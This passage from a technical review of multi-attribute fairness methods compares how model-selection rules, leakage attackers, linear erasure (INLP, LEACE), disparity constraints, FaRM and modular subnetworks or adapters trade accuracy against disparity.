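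These rules ignore accuracy. In *fairlib*, an open-source library of debiasing methods, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) describe two common ways to include it. Constrained selection picks the fairest model above a minimum accuracy, or the most accurate model above a minimum fairness. Distance to the optimum plots each model by accuracy and fairness and picks the one closest to an ideal point, where both are as high as possible. If the ideal is 100% accuracy and an average gap of zero, P is closest, at 18.1 points, followed by Q at 19.1, R at 20.2 and S at 25.

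The distance rule treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as equally valuable, which may not match what the developer wants. The result also depends on where the ideal point is set. If the ideal accuracy were 85%, the best this model can reach, Q would be closest at 7.2 points, followed by R at 8.1, P at 8.6 and S at 10. The rule would then select Q instead of P, although the models are the same.

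Real comparisons are just as sensitive to the rule used to choose settings. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues predicted 28 professions from short biographies and measured fairness across four groups defined by gender and economic status. They used seven rules to choose each method's settings on development data, then measured the distance to the ideal point on test data, with a smaller distance being better.

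| Rule for choosing the setting | One adversary | Ensemble with difference loss | Adversary that also receives the true label | Linear erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** | 41.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | **41.9** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** | 52.6 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** | 52.6 |
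| Highest fairness | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 | 41.9 |

Each method has the best result under at least one rule, though some of the leads are too small to mean much, such as 41.2 against 41.9. Results for the adversary that receives the true label range from 36.9 to 62.1 across rules, while the four methods differ by only 5 points when each uses the smallest distance.

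Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under their whole trade-off curve, which avoids choosing a setting. This helps a developer choose a method, but they still have to deploy one model with one set of weights.

Tuning effort also matters. When Shen and colleagues reran eight debiasing methods, four of them, including two adversarial ones, did better than in their original papers. They attribute this to better tuning and model selection.

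### Constant predictors and accuracy limits

In the invented table, S gives everyone the same answer, so all its gaps are zero and any rule that puts disparity first selects it. Raff and Sylvester apparently selected a constant predictor this way on the Adult data.

Sampling noise makes this worse. A useful model that is perfectly fair in the population will still show small gaps in a validation sample, while a constant predictor shows a gap of exactly zero and so scores better on fairness. With more groups, gaps are more likely to appear by chance.

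The distance rule does not always prevent this. On Adult, a constant predictor is right about 75% of the time, so it is about 25 points from the ideal. It would rank above a model with 84% accuracy and a 20-point gap, which is about 26 points away.

An accuracy limit rules out constant predictors if it applies to every run. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) considered only models that lost no more than 5 or 10 points of accuracy on development data, and chose the fairest of them. On tweet sentiment, the ordinary adversary under the 5-point limit had a test accuracy of 68.1% (standard deviation 10.1) and a fairness score of 92.9% (standard deviation 4.1) over five seeds.

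One collapsed run could explain both spreads. If one seed gave every tweet the same answer, with 50% accuracy and 100% fairness, and the other four had about 72.6% accuracy and 91.2% fairness, the means and standard deviations would almost exactly match the reported values. The collapsed run would lower the average accuracy but raise the average fairness. Loosening the limit to 10 points reduced accuracy to 62.5% and improved fairness by only 0.3 points, which is consistent with a second collapsed run.

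### When to stop training

Each checkpoint in a training run is a candidate model. Nicollier and colleagues trained an image encoder from random weights on CelebA, again without an adversary, and tracked how well a linear classifier could predict Attractive from the encoder's features. The gap is the equalised-odds gap for Male, and the figures are averages over four seeds.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Gap for Male |
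|---|---|---|
| 49 | 72.0% | 3.2% |
| 75 | 72.1% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 75.8% | 31.7% |

A developer who chose the most accurate checkpoint would gain 3.8 points of accuracy but make the gap ten times as large. Even between epochs 49 and 75, the gap more than doubled while accuracy hardly changed.

Nicollier and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because the debiasing term acted on the output of a small extra network, which they discarded after training, so the encoder's own features could still become more biased. The same could happen with an adversary attached to a different layer from the one a developer deploys, so the developer needs to measure disparity and leakage on the deployed layer.

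Choosing a checkpoint by fairness requires validation data with both task and attribute labels. If the adversary weights rise during training, early checkpoints were trained with lower weights, so a developer should compare checkpoints only after the weights reach their final values.

### Why the model needs fresh attackers

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* shows how misleading the training adversary can be. The main task was predicting the sentiment of tweets, and the protected attribute was race, inferred from dialect. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

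| Classifier predicting race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attacker, model trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| Training adversary after 50 epochs | 49.0% |
| New attacker, same development data | 56.0% |
| New attacker, tweets not used in adversarial training | 59.7% |

The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary, but it had the advantage of training after the encoder had stopped changing. The adversary's failure showed only that one network, at one point in training, could not adapt quickly enough to changes in the encoder.

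The best settings also differed between attributes. A weight of 5 hid age better than any other weight tested, but for race it left the model doing no better than guessing on the sentiment task. The best size for the adversary's hidden layer was 8,000 units for gender, 500 for age and the original 300 for race.

A single attacker may still be too weak to recover the protected attribute. Cerrato and colleagues attacked eight methods on six datasets using automated machine learning, which searches over classifier types and settings. This attack recovered the attribute from models trained with gradient reversal at many fairness weights. On the COMPAS reoffending data, those models made fair decisions at high weights, but the attack could still recover the attribute from their representations.

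A developer with several protected attributes needs an attacker for each one and at least one for the combination, because single-attribute attackers miss patterns like the xor example. Four binary attributes can be combined in 11 ways, counting every group of two or more. One joint attacker with 16 outputs covers all 11 in principle, but separate attackers for the six pairs have more examples per class and may find leakage that the joint attacker misses.

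The baseline for each attacker should be a classifier that ignores Z rather than one that guesses every class with equal probability. For equalised odds, the attacker and the baseline should also receive the true label, as the training adversary does.

### Certifying a limit on disparity

An attacker's score on a sample is only an estimate. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a statistical test. The developer chooses a limit ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method aims to return a representation from which no classifier can produce a demographic parity gap above ε.

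1. The method sets aside part of the data, 10% of the training set in the experiments, for the final test.
2. It trains an encoder on the rest, using a learned multiplier to keep the predicted test result within the limit.
3. It trains a separate attacker on the finished representation to predict the protected attribute.
4. It applies the attacker to the held-out people and calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.
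5. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The method does not try another encoder after a failure, because repeated tests on the same data would eventually pass an unfair model by luck. If a developer tested 36 unfair models at δ = 0.1, up to 3.6 would pass on average.

Luo and colleagues trained each method on 20 random training sets. With δ = 0.1, their own method stayed within the limit and returned a model, each at least 90% of the time. Several rival methods, including an adversarial one, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of these rates, since even 20 successes would be compatible with a true rate of 86%.

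The guarantee assumes that the held-out people resemble future users, that the sample is large enough for a t-test, and that the attacker is optimal. The last assumption is the weakest, because information that the attacker misses does not count towards the limit. The held-out test accounts for the uncertainty from sampling people, but a better attacker might still find more information.

The method can treat a combination of attributes as one attribute with many values, but small groups make the test hard to pass. Suppose ε is 0.04, δ is 0.1 and the attacker assigns half of each group to each class. Even if the measured difference is zero, the interval fits within the limit only if each group has at least about 850 held-out people. If the test uses 10% of the training data, each group needs about 8,500 people in total.

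### How much of a difference is noise

Ordinary comparisons between weights have the same problem. If a group has 50 people with a positive true label and a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error of that rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.11. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is ±0.16. In the invented table, the largest intersectional gaps of P, Q and R differ by at most 0.06, so a sample of this size is too small to rank them reliably. Reducing the margin for one group to ±0.02 would take about 1,500 people with a positive true label.

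The largest measured gap between groups is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of groups. If 16 groups of 50 all have a true rate of 0.8, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 0.20 on average, even though the model is fair. With four groups of 50, the average difference is about 0.12.

Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because only the people they treat differently affect the result. If the models disagree on five of the 50 people, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 0.09. That is still larger than many of the differences between models trained with neighbouring weights. Results also vary with the random seed, and a larger test set cannot reduce that variation.

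### A tuning procedure

The following order keeps the search small and saves one clean test for the end.

1. Choose the fairness criterion, the groups that matter, the maximum loss of accuracy and the selection rule before training anything.
2. Split the data into sets for training, validation and a final test. Count the people in every intersectional group, by true label if the criterion is equalised odds, and merge or drop groups that are too small to measure.
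3. Train the model without adversaries. Measure accuracy, disparity and leakage for every attribute and combination, including attributes that seem to need no protection.
4. Put the adversaries' losses on a common scale. Train the adversaries on the frozen encoder and adjust their size and learning rate until they match good attackers.
5. Try about six values of one shared weight, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Learned weights can provide another starting point.
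6. From the best value, double and halve each attribute's weight in turn, then repeat from the best result. For four attributes, two rounds add 16 settings.
7. At every checkpoint, reject models that break the accuracy limit or give nearly everyone in any group the same answer. Apply the selection rule to the rest.
8. Retrain the best three settings with five seeds each. Look at every run as well as the average, and treat settings whose differences are within the noise as tied.
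9. Train several kinds of fresh attacker on the frozen finalists, for single attributes and for combinations. Choose one model. For four attributes, the search has now taken about 37 debiased training runs instead of 6,480.
10. Test that model once on the final test set, with confidence intervals for every group. If it fails, collect new test data before trying another model, or report that no model met the limits.

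## Removing several attributes without joint adversarial training

Several methods hide attributes without training one encoder against several adversaries. Some delete the directions in the representation that reveal an attribute, some limit each group's disparity directly, and some train a separate, removable module for each attribute. Most avoid the instability of joint adversarial training. A developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up and which attribute to protect best, though that choice is implicit in some of these methods.

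### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works on the frozen representation Z of a finished model.

1. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from Z. The classifier's weight vector is the direction in which it reads the attribute.
2. It projects Z onto the nullspace of that vector, meaning all the directions perpendicular to it. The classifier then gives everyone the same score.
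3. It trains a new classifier on the projected Z and repeats the process until a classifier can no longer beat guessing.

Subramanian and colleagues extend this to several attributes by training one classifier per attribute and stacking the weight vectors in a matrix. The nullspace of this matrix is the intersection of the separate nullspaces, so the projected Z is perpendicular to every classifier's weight vector. Projecting for one attribute after another would not guarantee this, for the same reason as with gradients.

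Each round removes one dimension of Z for every weight vector, and one round is rarely enough. The vector that best separates two groups usually doesn't point along the line between their average representations, so after the projection the averages still differ in other directions, which the next classifier uses. Subramanian and colleagues trained one classifier for each of the 80 overlapping groups formed by four binary attributes, so each round removed 80 dimensions. Performance on the main task dropped drastically after four rounds.

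Their solution is to stack the vectors in each round and remove only the principal component, the single direction that best captures them. This removes only one dimension per round and gave a much better trade-off. The number of rounds sets the overall strength of debiasing, but the lengths of the vectors implicitly set the weighting between attributes.

In the worked game with two attributes, the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and removing their principal component leaves a best output of w = (0.6, 1.2). The leakage of A falls from 1 to 0.36, and the leakage of B rises from 0.04 to 0.36. If B's vector were twice as long, B would leak only 0.03, but A would leak 1.03, slightly more than without debiasing. The length of a classifier's vector depends on details such as its regularisation, which people don't usually choose with fairness in mind. Scaling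 all the vectors to the same length would at least make the weighting explicit.

### Linear erasure in one step

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replace the repeated classifiers with a formula. They prove that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation, which is equivalent to zero covariance between Z and the group labels. LEACE therefore rescales Z so that its variance is equal in all directions, removes the subspace that covaries with the labels, and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve zero covariance, this one changes Z the least on average.

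LEACE removes at most m − 1 dimensions to erase an attribute with m groups. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the category better than by always guessing the most common one.

The formula extends to several attributes if all their labels go into one list. Erasing four binary attributes then removes four dimensions. Erasing all 16 of their combinations removes at most 15, and this also covers the 80 overlapping groups, because each group's label is a sum of combination labels. Listing the combinations matters in the xor example, where Z has no covariance with A or with B. Erasing the two attributes separately would leave Z unchanged, but erasing their combinations would remove it.

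LEACE has no adversary weight to set. It removes all the linear information about every listed attribute, as an infinite λ would with linear adversaries. The developer can only choose which attributes to list, and can't compromise between them. In the worked game, A and B together cover both useful directions, so erasing both leaves a model that always outputs 0.

Erasing linear information also doesn't guarantee similar outcomes across groups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158.

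### What a non-linear attacker recovers

Equal averages do not stop an attacker that can use other differences between groups. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four pretrained image encoders, using 85 pairs of a task label and an attribute from CelebA. On new photographs, linear attackers reached an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. INLP has the same weakness. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) reports that a neural network could still identify gender from BERT's representations of biographies 94.9% of the time after INLP, compared with 99.6% before.

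He and colleagues also prove that if the task label correlates with the attribute, linear erasure cannot equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each label without making the label linearly unpredictable. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each label, which is a linear form of equalised odds.

They tested it on the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. The variant preserved more information about the diagnosis than ordinary LEACE did. A linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.907 on the original representations, 0.865 after the variant and 0.731 after LEACE. Both methods hid the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis, where the best attacker detected it with an AUROC of 0.77. The variant removes up to two dimensions for a binary attribute and a binary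 label, and it needs enough people in every combination of the two.

Stronger erasure removes more useful information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can protect against every non-linear attacker without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi removed nearly all the gender information from the biographies with a method that did not take the task into account, and accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 55.8%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace. The number of dimensions to remove must then be chosen to balance task performance against leakage, as λ is in adversarial training.

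*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) first passes Z through random cosine functions and then removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ. This removes some non-linear differences. The developer must choose the width of the functions and which group statistics to equalise.

KINDER was compared with INLP, LEACE and other projection methods on several protected attributes. On CelebA, INLP cut the gender gap from 6.6 to 3.4 but raised the age gap from 2.7 to 8.5, another case of spillover. On hospital records, INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy from 91.9% to between 78% and 80%, and the gap between intersectional groups grew from 46.6 to between 53 and 55. Most of the lost accuracy probably came from replacing the original head with a linear classifier, since the same replacement lowered KINDER's accuracy from 92.0% to 80.6%.

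The main tables in *KINDER* include no model trained against several adversaries. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare linear erasure, rate-distortion removal or separate modules with well-tuned multi-adversary training on the same data. The closest direct comparisons are a few years older and use a single set of tweets.

### Constraints on 80 groups

Subramanian and colleagues compared INLP with models that limit disparity directly. For each group g, the constrained model must satisfy

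γ_g |TPR_g − TPR| ≤ ν,

where TPR_g is the group's true positive rate, TPR is the overall rate and ν is the largest deviation allowed. The factor γ_g is either 1 or the inverse of the group's share of positive examples, which gives groups with few positives a tighter limit. Training learns a multiplier for each constraint, so the encoder plays against a list of numbers and not against other networks.

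The first dataset had 23,000 training tweets labelled for hate speech, with the author's gender, age, location and race as binary attributes. The second had 13,000 training biographies of nurses and surgeons, with gender and economic status as attributes. Each method covered either the groups of single attributes, the full intersections, or all the overlapping groups, of which there were 80 for the tweets and 8 for the biographies.

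The table shows test results for the fairest model that lost no more than 10% of its performance on development data. A violation is the distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The worst and average violations always cover all 80 or all 8 groups.

| Method and groups | Hate speech: F1 | Worst violation | Average violation | Occupation: F1 | Worst violation | Average violation |
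|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| INLP, single attributes | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| INLP, intersections | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| INLP, all groups | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 | 0.904 | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| Constraints, single attributes | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.031 | 0.940 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| Constraints, intersections | 0.746 | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
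| Constraints, all groups | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 0.137 | 0.035 |

For the same set of groups, constraints gave a lower average violation than INLP in all six comparisons and a lower worst violation in five. The comparison favours the constraints because they limit the disparity being measured, while INLP removes information about the attributes regardless of the label. INLP hardly reduced the average violation in the occupations dataset, where 90% of surgeons are men and 87% of nurses are women, so gender and the label are hard to separate.

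The hate-speech model with constraints on all 80 groups had the smallest maximum violation, but constraints on single attributes gave a lower average violation, 0.031 against 0.047. The same was true with a 5% allowance. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless describe the 80-group model as the fairest on both measures.

The worst violations are also noisy. With INLP on all 80 groups, the worst violation was 0.453 at the 5% allowance, which is higher than without debiasing, and 0.199 at the 10% allowance. The hate-speech test set has only 5,000 tweets to cover all the groups, and the paper gives one result per setting.

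With constraints, developers address the weighting problem by choosing ν instead of λ. This is an improvement, because ν limits a difference in true positive rates and means the same thing for every group when γ_g is 1. But using a single ν is still a choice to apply the same limit to every group. A developer who wants a stricter limit for race than for age has to set it separately.

### Rate-distortion removal

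The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, called FaRM, replaces the adversary with a formula for how widely the representations spread. For n vectors of dimension d, the number of bits per vector needed to store them with precision ε is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ).

R is larger when the vectors spread out in more directions. Let R(Z|A) be the average of the same quantity calculated within each group of attribute A, weighted by group size. The predictor minimises

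L_Y + λ[R(Z) − R(Z|A)].

The bracket is never negative, and it is zero when every group has the same matrix of average products ZZᵀ. The penalty therefore pushes the groups to occupy the same space. As written, the formula doesn't subtract each group's average, so the penalty can be zero even when a linear classifier could tell the groups apart. For example, if one group's vectors are the negatives of the other's, the two matrices are identical.

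FaRM has two versions for N attributes. The N-partition version sums one term per attribute, with the same λ for each. The 1-partition version puts the groups of all the attributes into one list and gives each person a membership of 1/N in each of their groups. If the attributes are age and gender, a young woman has a membership of 1/2 in "young" and 1/2 in "woman".

These two versions are the same objective with different weights. In the 1-partition version, the factor 1/N cancels inside the determinant and remains only in front of it. The combined term is therefore the average of the separate terms R(Z|A_k), and the penalty is 1/N of the N-partition penalty. With two attributes, 1-partition at λ = 0.01 is the same as N-partition at λ = 0.005. Both versions use one λ for all attributes, which leaves their relative weighting implicit, and neither directly penalises combinations of attributes.

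The test used PAN16, a set of tweets where the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's gender and age, both treated as binary. Leakage in the table is a neural network's F1 score for predicting the attribute minus the score from always guessing the largest group. AdS is an earlier adversarial method from the same researchers.

| Model | Task F1 | Leakage of age | Leakage of gender | Leakage of the combination |
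|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 88.6 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| AdS | 88.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| FaRM, N-partition | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| FaRM, 1-partition | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FaRM hid the combination much better than AdS did, but lost about 2 points on the task. When it protected age or gender alone, leakage was also 0.0 and it lost 1 point or less. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that removing several attributes robustly helps to hide their combinations. That held on this dataset, but the xor example shows that it need not hold in general. The small differences between the two FaRM versions must come from the halved weight or from chance. We can't tell which from the table, because it gives one result per method and no measure of spread.

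With a single attribute, the results hardly changed for λ between 0.0001 and 1, but at λ = 10 the model failed to learn the task. Such a wide range makes λ easy to choose, although nobody has shown that the range stays as wide with several attributes.

A single shared weight can also penalize some attributes more than others. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) trains one encoder per unwanted attribute to find the features that reveal it. It then fine-tunes the main model with a penalty on how strongly the model's loss responds to changes in the directions of those features. The penalty uses a weight of 0.01 for all attributes, but each attribute's term grows with the square of the length of its feature vector. An encoder that produces vectors twice as long therefore gives its attribute four times the effective weight.

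### Separate modules combined on demand

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, keep the adversaries but train a separate subnetwork for each attribute. A subnetwork is a sparse set of changes to a language model's weights, affecting at most 1% of them in the larger model tested. Each subnetwork is trained to defeat the adversaries for one attribute while preserving task performance. To hide gender and age together, the developer adds both sets of changes to the original weights.

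Developers can tune the debiasing for each attribute separately, which avoids searching a large grid of weights. However, no subnetwork learns to correct the side effects of the others.

Combining separately trained modules can fail badly in the worked game. With a weight of 4, protecting A alone changes w from (1, 1) by (−0.80, 0), and protecting B alone changes it by (0.10, −0.13). Adding both changes gives w = (0.30, 0.87). A then leaks 0.09, about the same as with joint training, but B leaks 0.27, almost seven times as much as without any debiasing and about nine times as much as with joint training at the same weights. Separate training postpones the weighting problem until the modules are combined, when there is no more training to solve it.

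Hauzenberger and colleagues tested the method on PAN16, this time with five age groups. They trained the subnetworks either alongside the main model or after it was finished. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs. An attacker who guessed would get a balanced accuracy of 50% for gender and 20% for age.

| Model | Task accuracy | Attacker, gender | Attacker, age |
|---|---|---|---|
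| No debiasing | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 70.4 ± 2.2 | 53.6 ± 3.2 |
| Whole model trained against both adversaries | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 51.7 ± 1.4 | 33.9 ± 1.8 |
| Alongside: gender and age subnetworks added | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 52.8 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 0.8 |
| Afterwards: gender subnetwork only | 93.7 ± 0.1 | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.3 |
| Afterwards: age subnetwork only | 93.7 ± 0.1 | 63.7 ± 0.9 | 31.7 ± 2.8 |
| Afterwards: gender and age subnetworks added | 92.3 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 2.8 |
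| Afterwards: one subnetwork for both attributes | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 52.6 ± 2.2 | 30.9 ± 0.5 |

Combining the subnetworks kept almost all of their protection. Subnetworks trained alongside the model did about as well as joint adversarial training. When the two subnetworks were trained afterwards and then combined, accuracy was 1.4 points lower and gender was 5 points easier to recover than with a single subnetwork trained for both attributes. Both differences are well outside the noise, so joint training still had an advantage.

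PAN16 is an easy test of combining protections because, unlike in the worked game, protecting either attribute also helped hide the other. Hauzenberger and colleagues acknowledge that one dataset with two attributes does not show how the method would work with more.

*Parameter-efficient On-demand Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) uses adapters, small networks inserted into a frozen language model. It trains one adapter for the task and one for each attribute, freezes them all, and then trains a fusion layer that mixes their outputs. The fusion layer trains on the task loss and all the adversaries' losses together, so some joint adversarial training remains, on a smaller scale. Each reversed gradient has its own multiplier γ_i, which acts as the weight λ_i, although the formula for the combined loss shows no weights.

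On PAN16, the combined adapters reached 93.2% task accuracy, the same as the task adapter alone. Attackers' balanced accuracy was 52.5% for gender and 23.2% for age, about as low as with an adapter for that attribute alone. Training the whole model against both adversaries gave 92.8% task accuracy, with attackers at 55.0% for gender and 30.9% for age.

This apparent advantage over joint training is uncertain because the two papers' baselines differ widely. Without debiasing, Kumar and colleagues' attackers recovered age with a balanced accuracy of 28.1%, compared with 53.6% for Hauzenberger and colleagues, although both teams fine-tuned the same language model on the same dataset. Joint training appeared to fail on age in one experiment and to remove more than half of the attackers' advantage over guessing in the other. Differences in training or in the attackers may explain these discrepancies,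 so the two papers' figures are not enough to tell whether adapters or subnetworks work better.
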